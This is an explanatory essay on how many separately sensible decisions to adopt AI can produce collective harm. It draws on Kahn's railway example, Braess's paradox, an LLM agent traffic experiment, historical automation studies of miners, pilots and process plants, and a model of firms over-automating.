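# How individually correct decisions to deploy AI can add up to social harm

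## What does it mean for harm to come from decisions that are each correct?

An organisation considering an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually treats it as a single decision and checks whether the system works, is legal and pays. Thousands of organisations and millions of people now make such decisions separately, and together they can affect jobs, skills, prices or political influence in ways that none of them considered. Economists, computer scientists and researchers who study sociotechnical systems (people, rules and machines that work as one whole) have proposed several mechanisms by which this happens. The problem is older than AI, and its best-known statement concerns a railway.

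Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* describes a passenger rail line that served Ithaca, New York, in the 1950s. It ran in all weather, year-round, and was the most reliable way into town. But it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The line didn't earn enough, and the railway closed it in May 1959, to the dismay of the same travellers.

Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University, took this case as the starting point for his 1966 essay "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". Each traveller had decided only about one trip, whereas the railway made a single, permanent decision about whether to run trains at all. Kahn argued that if a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market turns their choices into one large outcome X, the same hundred people would not necessarily have voted for X. Every trip by car contributed slightly to the loss of the train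 service, but no traveller had reason to take this into account, because one ticket more or less could not save the line.

As a test, Kahn proposed asking each resident how much they would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service available. Suppose, for illustration, that the line costs $100,000 a year to run and 2,000 residents each spend $30 a year on tickets. That brings in $60,000, so the line closes. If each resident would have pledged $55 a year to be sure of a train in a snowstorm, the pledges would have totaled $110,000, and closing the line destroyed $10,000 of value a year. The ticket office sold only trips, so residents had no way to pay for the assurance that a train would be there.

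The Ithaca example is weaker than the argument it illustrates. Kahn relied on introspection for his claim that people would have pledged more to keep the train than they spent on fares. Even if he was right, the pledges would also have had to cover the cost of running the trains. Passenger rail was shrinking across the country. A New York Central executive estimated, according to American Heritage, that the number of intercity passenger trains fell from eleven thousand in 1946 to thirteen hundred in 1964. Ithaca might well have lost its train no matter how anyone had framed the choice.

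### Three tests for one decision

A decision is locally correct if it is feasible, lawful and beneficial for whoever makes it. Feasible means that the system does the job, and beneficial means that the decision, judged on its own, does the decision-maker more good than harm. All three tests assess a single decision and assume that everyone else's behaviour stays the same. For example, a bank can establish that a lending model predicts defaults well among its own past applicants, but that doesn't show what would happen if every bank in a town used the model.

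Arrow (1970), in *Political and Economic Evaluation of Social Effects and Externalities*, makes a serious argument that individually correct decisions can be enough under one condition. If people buy or sell everything that affects their welfare at known prices, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Kahn's problem then disappears. Arrow called this condition the universality of markets and thought it plainly false of the real world, partly because most future goods have no market today. There was no market, for example, in seats on next February's train.

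The condition also fails when a choice affects people who took no part in it. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the chooser, and that the chooser therefore ignores. Arrow treats an externality as a missing market. If every neighbour could sell or refuse permission for a factory's smoke, the price of permission would make the factory take the damage into account. No such market forms when sellers cannot exclude people who don't pay, as with clean air, or when each deal has only one possible buyer and one seller and bargaining costs more than it is worth.

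*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy a capable AI system that attackers might breach. The firm maximises its own profit, while a planner who cared about everyone would also subtract the expected breach losses that fall on outsiders. The planner never deploys more than the firm does, yet the firm's choice is correct by its own accounts. Economists' usual answer is to make the firm liable for those losses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this is harder with AI agents, programs that place orders and take other actions on a user's behalf, because a harm can be charged to an actor only if someone can trace it to that actor. An agent may also repeat an error many times before anyone checks.

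### When the best choice is the bad one

Two researchers, Ana and Ben, add AI-drafted entries to a reference work that both of them use. Either can check a draft before posting it. Checking takes the checker three hours and later saves each of them two hours. The table gives the net hours each gains.

| | Ben checks | Ben does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana checks** | Ana +1, Ben +1 | Ana −1, Ben +2 |
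| **Ana does not check** | Ana +2, Ben −1 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

Whether or not Ben checks, Ana does better by not checking. If he checks, she gains two hours instead of one, and if he doesn't, she breaks even instead of losing an hour. Not checking is therefore her dominant strategy, the best choice for her whatever the others do, and it is Ben's too. Both end up with nothing when they could each have gained an hour. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody would benefit by changing their own move alone. A game in which dominant strategies lead everyone to a result they all like less than another possible one is a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the researchers Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prisoners.

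The loss from skipped checks grows with the group. With ten researchers on the same terms, one check saves twenty hours in total, but it takes the checker three hours and saves them only two. If all ten checked, each would be seventeen hours ahead. Ana and Ben might manage to keep checking, because they meet every day and each can respond to a skipped check by skipping one too. Ten thousand strangers can't hold each other to it in this way. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) treats the choice between handing work to AI and verifying it as a dilemma of this kind. The dilemma remains when software makes the choice. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that competent agents acting rationally for their users can still produce poor results for the group.

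In a stranger case, the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can slow every driver down. The numbers below come from his 1968 paper, published in English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005), and are easier to follow if read as minutes.

Six cars drive from a start to a finish by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch that takes 10 minutes times the number of cars on it, and a wide stretch that takes 50 minutes plus one minute for each car on it. One route begins with its narrow stretch and the other ends with it. Three cars take each route, so each trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

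Now the city builds a link from the end of the first narrow stretch to the beginning of the other, which takes 10 minutes plus one per car. With traffic as it stands, the new path would take 30 + 10 + 30 = 70 minutes, so drivers switch to it. They stop switching when each of the three paths has two cars. Each narrow stretch then carries four cars and takes 40 minutes, each wide stretch takes 52 and the link takes 12. The old routes take 40 + 52 = 92 minutes, and the new one takes 40 + 12 + 40 = 92. No driver can save time by switching alone, though every trip is now nine minutes longer than before the city built the link.

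No driver in this example has a dominant strategy, since the best route depends on where the others are. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) notes that Braess's paradox, like the prisoner's dilemma, has an inefficient Nash equilibrium. Unlike in the dilemma, the group becomes worse off because of an extra option that any one driver would welcome. The paradox can also occur without drivers. *Fewer Paths, Better Performance* (2026) finds it in data-centre networks, where a central configuration fixes the routes. It arises from several possible routes, delays that grow with load, and route choices that ignore congestion elsewhere.

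Nagurney and Nagurney (2020), in *The Braess Paradox*, report that the paradox appears in this network only when demand is between about 2.6 and 8.9 cars. With fewer cars the link helps, and with more cars nobody uses it. Tolls of 30 on the narrow stretches and 3 on the wide ones also restore the 83-minute pattern without closing the link. The paper also lists places where traffic improved after a closure, including 42nd Street in New York in 1990, a street in Stuttgart and a tunnel in Seoul. However, many of these accounts come from newspapers, and researchers can seldom hold demand steady on a real road. Some drivers may have stayed at home, which is a different mechanism. Real traffic may also never settle into an equilibrium, as *Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks* (2026) notes.

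### Four structures that look alike

Externalities are one of several structures that produce bad collective results, and people often lump them all together as "collective action problems". The differences matter because a fix for one can be useless against another.

The sign of an externality is that the chooser would do the same thing even if they knew exactly what everyone else would do. Ana skips the check whether or not she believes Ben's promise. Talking doesn't change the payoffs, so a promise is not worth keeping, and the remedy has to change the payoffs through a charge, a rule or an enforceable contract. Arrow considered social norms a partial substitute with drawbacks of their own, so a conversation that creates a norm may do some good. Arms races also involve externalities. In the model in *Cognitive Debt* (2026), heavier AI use by everyone raises the benchmark used to measure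 each person. Everyone would prefer that all use less, but each person gains by keeping their own use high.

A coordination failure is different because the better outcome would last if people could reach it. For example, two hospitals may use incompatible record formats, and each would gladly adopt a common one, but only if the other does. The test for a coordination failure is whether every party would switch if it were sure the others would too. A phone call would solve the hospitals' problem, since neither has any reason to back out once both have announced the switch. This is the only one of the four structures that talking alone can generally solve. Coordinating gets harder with thousands of parties and old equipment to replace, and the bad outcome can then become lock-in, where a technology stays in use because it is already in use.

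In a feedback loop, the result of one decision becomes an input to the next. Suppose a bus company uses a model to predict which routes will be quiet and cuts the service on them. Passengers stop using the reduced service, and next year's data confirm the forecast. Computer scientists call this performative prediction, and *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) lists it among the hazards of deployment, along with sudden shifts to a worse state once behaviour crosses a threshold. An analyst can identify a loop by holding the recycled input fixed and checking whether the drift stops. A single company can be caught in a loop with no other party to negotiate with, and two companies that agree on everything will stay in one until one of them changes what goes into the next decision.

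Correlated error means that many decision-makers go wrong together. If three reviewers each miss 5% of faults independently, all three will miss about one fault in 8,000. If they all rely on one system that misses 5% of faults, all three will miss one in twenty. Each reviewer is as accurate as before, so the problem shows up only in how often they fail together. Comparing notes does not help much either, because the reviewers will have reached the same conclusions.

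*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which fifty agents running on one GPT model repeatedly chose between two identical roads. An even split would have given everyone a travel time of 60 minutes. When a daily tip named the less crowded road, the average was 64 minutes. When the tip also warned that many drivers would see it and switch, about 96% of the agents stayed on the same crowded road and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 cars on one road and three on the other, an agent that switched alone would have cut its time from 95 minutes to 26, yet none of the ten test populations escaped this pattern within 100 rounds. Twelve groups of people playing the same game stayed close to an even split.

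Each agent was making a mistake, so the outcome was neither a Nash equilibrium nor a prisoner's dilemma. The harm came from all of them making the same mistake at once. When only five of the twenty agents received the warning and the rest saw travel times, the average trip took 65 minutes, against 95 when all twenty received it. Two other model families shifted the same way without freezing on one road, and the GPT model did not fully freeze with its reasoning mode on, so the size of the effect depends on the model and the wording. In a game this simple, the agents could have solved the problem by talking and assigning roads, since an even split is stable. Outside the laboratory, people who share an error usually don't know about it, so they have no reason to discuss it.

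The experiment also shows why it matters to distinguish an agent's decisions from a person's decision to use the agent. The agents chose roads badly, but a commuter's decision to let an agent choose could still be locally correct if the agent is cheap and does well in ordinary traffic.

Real cases mix these structures. Ithaca had an externality, because each car trip took revenue from a train service that others relied on. It also had a feedback loop if lower revenue led to worse service and then to fewer passengers.

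### What counts as an aggregate harm

An aggregate harm is a loss that appears only when many locally correct decisions are taken together. To establish one, a critic has to name an alternative that was available, a group that would have been better off under it, and a mechanism by which the separate decisions caused the loss. In Braess's example, the alternative is the network without the link, the losers are all six drivers, and the mechanism is congestion on the narrow stretches. In the Ithaca case, the losers and the mechanism are clear enough, but nobody knows whether the pledges would have paid for the trains, so the alternative may not have been available.

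Whether individually correct decisions add up to harm depends mostly on which alternatives were available. A world in which nobody invented the technology is seldom one that anyone could have chosen. Arrow insisted that anyone who proposes to replace a market's result must count the costs of the replacement, including the cost of finding out what people want. Kahn's own remedy, putting the large choice to people as one package, has the same problem. Governments are the obvious bodies to offer such packages, but lobbying and short-sightedness often stop them from offering the right ones, according to the website Living Economics' summary of Kahn.

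Several complaints about AI fall outside this definition. If a hospital buys a diagnostic system that doesn't work, the decision was a mistake and fails the feasibility test whatever other hospitals do. A fraudster who clones voices to rob pensioners is misusing the technology, and that act is already illegal on its own. Ordinary economic change doesn't count either. When a better product takes customers from an older one, the older firm's loss comes through prices, and in Arrow's framework such a loss can be efficient. Whether society should compensate the firm is a question about the distribution of income, which the efficiency theorem doesn't settle. Job losses from automation may or may not count, and some economists have built models in which even the firms that automate end up poorer.

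That leaves two kinds of harm. In the prisoner's dilemma and on Braess's roads, everyone loses, so everyone should welcome a way out. Far more often, some people gain while others lose, as with the firm whose breached system exposes outsiders. In such cases, critics have to show who loses and how large the losses are compared with the gains, and they should expect the winners to disagree.

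## What did studies of earlier automation find about effects nobody chose?

AI is too new for anyone to have measured most of its long-run effects, but earlier machines have been around for decades. In British coal mining, researchers found men using the same machinery under two kinds of organisation, so they could compare the usual result with a real alternative.

### Coal mining

In 1949 the British coal industry had just been nationalised, and output wasn't keeping pace with mechanisation. Men were leaving for factory jobs, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%, as Eric Trist recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981). In 1951 Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published "Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting". Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical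 Systems* describes it as a study of how a new technology tore apart the miners' social structure.

Before mechanization, small groups of miners did the whole job of getting the coal out. Longwall mining put dozens of men on one long coal face and gave each a single task. Supervisors had to take over the coordinating that the groups had done for themselves, and according to Trist, the supervisors became coercive.

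Trist and Bamforth had also seen a different way of staffing a mechanised face, which miners had proposed in the Haighmoor seam at Bamforth's old pit in South Yorkshire. The miners swapped jobs and shifts and needed little supervision. Absence was low and output was high. The regional coal board stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in the 1951 paper, because it feared raising hopes that longwall pits could not meet.

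Trist's team later found longwall faces in County Durham that worked in this way. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared one of them with an ordinary face in the same seam that used the same cutting technology. Getting the coal took a cycle of three shifts. Men undercut the coal with a machine and blasted it loose, then "fillers" shovelled it onto a conveyor and propped up the roof, and finally "pullers" moved the conveyor forward for the next day.

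On the ordinary face, 38 men belonged to 14 groups, and management paid each group for its own task. The cutters earned money by the yard, so they didn't mind leaving some coal for the fillers to dig out. The fillers earned money by the ton and gave little thought to how their props would affect the pullers. The pullers left old props in the path of the cutting machine. Management paid extra for the work this caused, so the men who had to do it didn't object. On the other face, 41 men shared one pay packet equally and rotated through the jobs.

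| | Separate groups | One shared group |
|---|---|---|
| Face time spent on extra work | 32% | under 1% |
| Shifts missed | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Cycles behind schedule after filling | 69% | 5% |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

The separate groups spent 32% of their time on extra work. Only 7 percentage points of that were unavoidable, and the other 25 were work that one group had made for another. This is an externality, and it passes the tests for an aggregate harm because the shared face was an available alternative, the mechanism is visible, and both the men and the mine were worse off for it. Nobody at the mine had noticed, and the manager had recommended the ordinary face to the researchers as a typical one with pretty good conditions.

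The comparison covers only one pair of faces. The coal was thicker on the shared face, so the researchers had to estimate what each face could have produced, and they expected the best ordinary faces to outperform the worst shared ones. A second comparison, with fewer differences to adjust for, looked at two neighbouring shared faces that used the same equipment under the same pay agreement. The face where men swapped jobs more freely had 8% absence, against 10% on the other, and got out 2 to 3% more of the available coal.

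Drawing on the mines, Trist proposed treating a workplace as a sociotechnical system, in which output and job satisfaction both depend on how well the equipment and the organisation of the people fit each other. Engineers had previously organised work however the machinery seemed to require, and employers had then tried to make up for any harm to workers with better pay or friendlier management.

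### The ironies of automation

The Durham miners still did the work themselves, but in automated factories the machines did most of it, and people watched them and stepped in when something went wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why that arrangement tends to fail. She wrote mainly about process plants, where operators keep quantities such as temperature and flow on target.

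Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" describes a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and has to monitor the system and take over if it fails.

Operators who take over from an automated system need manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Someone who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again. Operators also need knowledge of how the plant behaves, which they retain only by using that knowledge, and a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get that feel. An operator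 who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than in normal running.

Monitoring is no easier. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when they fail. The operator must also judge whether the computer's decisions are right, even though the company installed it because it makes better decisions than the operator.

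When automation erodes operators' skills, the loss can stay hidden for a generation. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned their skills under manual control, and that their successors would never have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

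None of this shows that automation makes a plant more dangerous overall. Suppose a plant has 200 disturbances a year, and operators who handle them all by hand get 5% wrong, or ten a year. A new controller then deals correctly with 198 of them and leaves the operators the two hardest, of which they get half wrong because they are out of practice. The plant now has one failure a year instead of ten, so it is worse off only if that failure does more than ten times as much harm as an ordinary one used to. But the fairer comparison is with the same controller plus regular training. If trained operators got a quarter of the hard cases wrong, there would be one failure every two years, so skipping the training would have doubled the number of failures.

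Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or giving them simulator practice if managers dismissed that idea. She admitted that simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults. She reasoned from earlier experiments and took no new measurements, so her predictions needed testing.

### What airline pilots forgot

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested sixteen working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged about 17,800 flying hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a programmed route and works out each next step. They flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (the climb away from an abandoned landing) with different amounts of automation. A 747 pilot sat beside them and did what they asked, but gave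 no advice.

The sixteen pilots still flew well by hand. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 1 of 48 cases on autopilot and in 5 of 48 when flying by hand, and the study found no significant effect of automation in that phase. Yet only two of the pilots said they at least sometimes practised with all the aids turned off.

Navigation was much worse. The researchers took away the computer and had the pilots find their way by radio beacons and charts, which all of them had learned to do in early training but none had practised recently. Only one pilot made no significant errors. Four never set the final approach course, three went below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after the missed approach.

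The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the automatic warnings. When all the airspeed readings became false, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but fifteen of the sixteen still followed the readings until the warning of an approaching stall went off, and half of them set it off four or more times.

Bainbridge had worried about both manual and mental skills, but the pilots in this study were weak mainly in the mental ones. An older experiment cited by Casner and colleagues found the same split in people who had not flown for four months. But the 2014 study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it can't show how much skill the sixteen pilots had lost. And a normal co-pilot would have caught some of the mistakes.

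Mind-wandering may be one cause. Pilots reported thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% of the time when it wasn't. Those whose minds wandered more tended to make more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), but there were only sixteen pilots, and the less attentive ones may have been worse at navigating to begin with. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed, so training didn't obviously help.

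On any one flight, letting the computer navigate is sensible, and the pilot loses almost nothing by skipping practice once, just as Ithaca's travellers lost almost nothing by skipping the train once. But the lost practice adds up over years of such flights, and it harms the passengers on the flight where the computer fails. Researchers have since begun asking whether current AI tools wear down skills in the same way.

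### How organisations drift toward accidents

An organisation can also lose its margin of safety while everyone in it is doing a reasonable job. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial safety at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, modelled how this happens.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured all the ways of doing a job as a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers cut costs to stay away from bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to work to avoid overload. Both pressures push the organisation toward the accident boundary. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen likened to Brownian motion, the random jostling of tiny particles. The two pressures turn these random variations into a steady drift, which safety campaigns push against.

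Breaking rules is a normal part of this process. Rasmussen pointed out that people practically never follow instructions exactly, and that civil servants can strike simply by following theirs. After an accident, investigators can therefore nearly always find someone who broke a rule. He was not surprised that accident reviews often name human error as a deciding factor in 70 to 80% of cases.

Rasmussen's main example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized in March 1987 just after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. He drew the causes as a tree with two main branches. One led to a less stable ship: a shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the people in charge of passengers let too many aboard. The other led to an unsafe way of leaving port. The company had moved the ship to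 Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, so the crew changed their docking procedure. Managers pushed to save time, and the crew's working patterns encouraged shortcuts. A single act was then enough to set off the disaster. Each person was trying to save money or time in their own department, and none could see how far the others had already reduced the margin of safety.

A small calculation shows why such a drift is hard to notice. Suppose a ship has four independent safeguards, each fails one time in ten, and an accident happens only if all four fail. The chance of an accident is then 1 in 10,000. If each of four departments lets its own safeguard slip until it fails one time in five, the chance rises to 1 in 625, which is sixteen times as high, although each department has only doubled its own failure rate.

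The ferry is an imperfect example of locally correct decisions, because carrying more passengers than the rules allow is unlawful. Rasmussen's evidence came from court reports on accidents, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, so it leaves out companies that faced the same pressure and never had a disaster. Chernobyl was a Soviet state power station, which doesn't fit well with his emphasis on aggressive competition. The model is also a diagram without measured quantities, so a manager can't use it to judge how close the boundary is.

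### Housework

Similar effects appeared in the home. Between 1920 and 1960, American households replaced their wood and coal stoves and took up other new machines. *Less Work For Mother?*, in Invention & Technology, likens this change to an industrial revolution. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in her 1983 book *More Work for Mother* that these machines did not shorten housewives' working week. Introducing an interview with Cowan in *Is Women's Liberation A Myth?*, Coulter said that full-time homemakers in the 1980s worked almost as many hours as their predecessors three hundred years earlier.

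Cowan argued that the machines replaced other people's labour. By her account, a housewife in 1950 could achieve on her own the middle-class standard of health and cleanliness that had taken a staff of three or four in 1850. Daminger, in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, adds that the standard also rose. Wearing the same shirt for several days became unacceptable, and vacuum cleaners revealed dirt that brooms left behind.

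Suppose a family once spent four hours washing one load of laundry every two weeks. With a machine, each load takes 40 minutes, but the family now expects clean clothes more often and needs to do three loads a week. It still spends two hours a week on laundry, but washes six times as many loads.

The economist Valerie Ramey later produced better estimates of these hours. *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the time American housewives without jobs spent on housework fell by about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965. Ramey could account for all of that decline by the number and ages of children and by women's increased education, which leaves little to attribute to appliances. The figures up to 1965 support Cowan, but after that housewives' hours fell by another seven a week, and changes in the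 household explained almost none of that decline. Men did about 13 more hours of housework a week in 2005 than in 1900.

Hours of housework did eventually fall, but economic historians still disagree about why household machines saved so little time before 1965. Whether there was any harm depends on the reason. If families simply wanted cleaner clothes and better meals, they got them, along with less drudgery, and there was no harm. If each family washed more because its neighbours did, they might all have preferred a lower standard that none of them could adopt alone. Figures on hours don't show which explanation is right.

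### Where the harm did not come

Automation also sometimes went better than critics of the time would have expected. British miners, for example, lost less control over their work than the story of longwall mining suggests. Allsop and Wray's *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working* found that they kept a good deal of it even as mines adopted several new technologies and changed how miners were paid. They lost it only when full automation came with surveillance systems that let managers see exactly what they were doing.

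Automation can also free people to think. Bainbridge cited a simulator study in which pilots planned further ahead during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was flying, apparently because they no longer had to control the plane by hand. But in bad flying conditions, the same pilots planned less. Another experiment found that an autopilot improved control in a complex cockpit but worsened it in a simple task, so its value depended on how busy the person was.

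Trist described the Standard Motor Company, a British car maker where large groups of workers ran much of the shop floor in the 1950s. The company had only 70 foremen for 12,000 employees. It automated much earlier than its competitors and paid far higher wages, yet its costs per car were lower. Over five years its market share grew more than that of other British car makers. These results came from Seymour Melman, who didn't know of the Tavistock group's work, so they don't depend on Trist's enthusiasm for self-managing teams. Later managers opposed the arrangement because it shared too much power.

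The Calico Mills in Ahmedabad, India, tried something similar in 1953, when a Tavistock researcher suggested that a group of workers might take charge of a group of automatic looms. The workers returned the next day with their own plan, and the results beat expectations. The company later extended the method to its older, non-automatic looms. Other mill owners didn't copy it, and a union leader told Trist that those owners hadn't wanted to share power. Over the years, the non-automatic sheds returned to the old way of working as training lapsed and new managers arrived. The automatic sheds kept the group method and their high output.

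## Why might firms replace more workers than is good for the firms themselves?

Competing firms can harm one another by replacing staff with AI. Each firm cuts its own costs, but the people it lays off have less to spend, and some of that money would have gone to its rivals. Something similar happened on the ordinary coal face in Durham, where each group of men made work for the next and the mine paid for it.

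*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this idea mathematically. In the model, competition pushes firms to automate so far that both workers and owners end up poorer than if the firms had decided together how much to automate.

### The model

Seven firms sell the same product at the same price. Each has a fixed number of positions, and a person or an AI system would produce the same amount in any of them. A person costs w and AI costs c, so a firm saves s = w − c on each position it automates. If a person costs $50,000 a year and AI costs $15,000, the firm saves $35,000 a year.

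A displaced worker recovers a share η of the old wage w through another job or benefits. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products, so each automated position reduces the industry's sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. If the old wage is $50,000, displaced workers recover 30% of it, and workers spend half their income in the industry, ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × $50,000 = $17,500.

The N firms share the industry's sales equally, so the firm that automates the position loses only ℓ/N in revenue, which is $2,500 with seven firms. Its six rivals lose the other $15,000, and the firm has no reason to care about that loss.

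Some positions are also harder to automate than others. Falk and Tsoukalas represent this with a friction k. Once a firm has automated a share α of its positions, fitting AI into the next one costs kα. If k is one year's wage, or $50,000, fitting AI into the first position costs almost nothing, the middle one costs $25,000 and the last costs $50,000.

A firm acting alone keeps automating until the integration cost, kα, equals the saving minus the firm's own share of the lost sales, s − ℓ/N. The competitive rate is therefore (s − ℓ/N)/k, which here is ($35,000 − $2,500) / $50,000, or 65%. If the seven firms chose together, they would count all the lost sales and stop at (s − ℓ)/k, which is 35%. The over-automation gap is the difference between the two rates, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, or 30 percentage points.

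When every firm replaces 35% of its workers, each earns $3,060 more per position than it did with no AI, or 0.061 of a year's wage. At 65%, each earns only $810 more, or 0.016 of a year's wage, and the average income of the industry's original workers falls from 0.755 of a wage to 0.545. The next table shows why no firm stops at 35% on its own, by giving one firm's extra profit per position compared with no automation anywhere.

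| | The other six automate 35% | The other six automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm automates 35%** | +$3,060 | −$1,440 |
| **The firm automates 65%** | +$5,310 | +$810 |

Automating 65% pays better in both columns, so it is a dominant strategy, just as skipping the check was for Ana and Ben. A pact would help only if every firm joined and kept to it. If three of the seven agreed to take one another's sales into account, they would each cut back to 55%, and the other four would stay at 65%. A firm also can't easily see how much work its rivals have AI do. By the time it found out that a rival had cheated, the rival would already have spent money it couldn't get back.

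Some people gain from the extra automation. Firms in the model always sell everything they make, so when spending falls, prices fall. Customers whose income comes from outside the industry can then buy more, and AI suppliers sell more. Falk and Tsoukalas call over-automation a deadweight loss, meaning a loss to one side that isn't a gain to the other, but they count only the money incomes of the industry's workers and owners. They acknowledge that this understates buyers' gains when AI raises output and lowers prices.

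### More rivals, better AI

In this model, competition makes firms' decisions worse. A monopolist bears the whole loss of sales from its layoffs and replaces 35% of its workers. With two firms the rate is 52.5%, with seven it is 65%, and with a hundred it is almost 70%. New firms therefore widen the gap between the rate firms choose and the rate that would be best for them collectively. If layoffs push wages down, replacing people saves less and firms do less of it, which narrows the gap, but each firm still bears only its own fraction of the lost sales.

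Cheaper AI doesn't widen the gap. If the cost falls to, say, $10,000 a position, the competitive rate rises to 75% and the joint optimum to 45%, so the gap is still 30 points. AI that produces more than a person would does widen it, because a firm that automates can then produce more than its rivals and take sales from them. Since all the firms do this, their market shares end up equal again and the gains cancel, but each has paid to automate more positions.

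Suppose AI produces 10% more than a person in the same position, and customers from outside the industry spend ten times one firm's original wage bill. Competition then raises the automation rate to 78%, while the rate that would maximize the firms' combined profit stays at 35%. Each firm earns less than it did before any of them automated, but their customers get about 8% more goods.

Mediocre AI can also leave firms worse off. If AI costs $40,000 a position, automating a position saves $10,000 but destroys $17,500 of sales across all the firms, so as a group they would do better not to use it. But each firm bears only $2,500 of the loss from a position it automates, so they all automate 15% of positions. Every firm ends up about $1,690 per position poorer than it would be without AI.

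The gap can disappear when AI is easy to install. If AI costs $15,000 and k is a third of a year's wage, both formulas give more than 100%, so firms automate every position whether they compete or cooperate. This is the right choice for owners' profits, but workers' average income falls to 30% of a wage. Any objection is then about how to divide the gains between owners and workers.

Falk and Tsoukalas also consider what happens if displaced workers end up better paid, which makes η greater than 1. Each automated position then adds to the industry's sales, but the firm that paid for it collects only a fraction of the benefit, so competition leads firms to automate too little instead of too much. With η at 1.2, firms automate 71% of positions when 80% would serve them best.

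### How realistic are the assumptions?

The example assumes that workers spend half their wages on products from their own employer and its six rivals, which hardly anyone does. If they spent 2%, which is still a lot for the staff of a law firm, firms would automate 69.8% of positions when automating 68.6% would be best for them. The gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to about one.

For λ to be large, the "industry" has to be something like the whole economy. That fits the argument's assumption of competition, because an economy has millions of firms and each bears almost none of the loss. But some of the money that firms save is also spent in that economy. When a $50,000 worker is replaced, $15,000 goes to an AI supplier and up to $35,000 to the firm's owners. If they spent as large a share of it in the same economy as the worker did, no demand would be lost. Falk and Tsoukalas's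 basic model assumes that owners spend nothing in the industry. In an extension, they let some capital income be spent there, and the gap narrowed but didn't close. The size of the real gap would depend on how much less owners and AI suppliers spend than workers do.

If layoffs reduced spending, a central bank could also cut interest rates to replace the lost demand. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, describes the opposite case. The boom in data centres and technology shares is adding demand to an American economy that was already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, so interest rates go up and hold back other investment, such as housing. Rate cuts would not rescue a particular industry whose customers had lost their jobs, and they work less well when rates are already near zero, but the possibility of using them is a serious objection to applying the model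 to a whole country.

The assumption that displaced workers recover slowly has better support. Falk and Tsoukalas cite research on earlier layoffs, in which workers suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. In UCLA's *Job loss and AI-exposed jobs*, the sociologists Jennie Brand and Xi Song describe a "mobility trap", in which people who change occupation often land in another declining one and are no better off. Their examples of highly exposed jobs include payroll clerks, medical transcriptionists and translators. Less than 1% of the payroll and bookkeeping clerks in their LinkedIn data listed a skill in generative AI.

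### Other theories of excessive automation

Falk and Tsoukalas's result is unusual in that firms hurt themselves. Other economists have argued that firms automate so much that workers, or society as a whole, lose more than the firms gain.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe several ways a new machine affects demand for workers. It takes over tasks that people did, but it also makes production cheaper, so customers buy more or have money left for other things, which creates work elsewhere. Over time, people also find new tasks that only humans can do. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that in the United States, new tasks roughly made up for those lost to machines in the four decades after 1947, but made up for only about half of the loss in the next three decades, when machines took over tasks faster.

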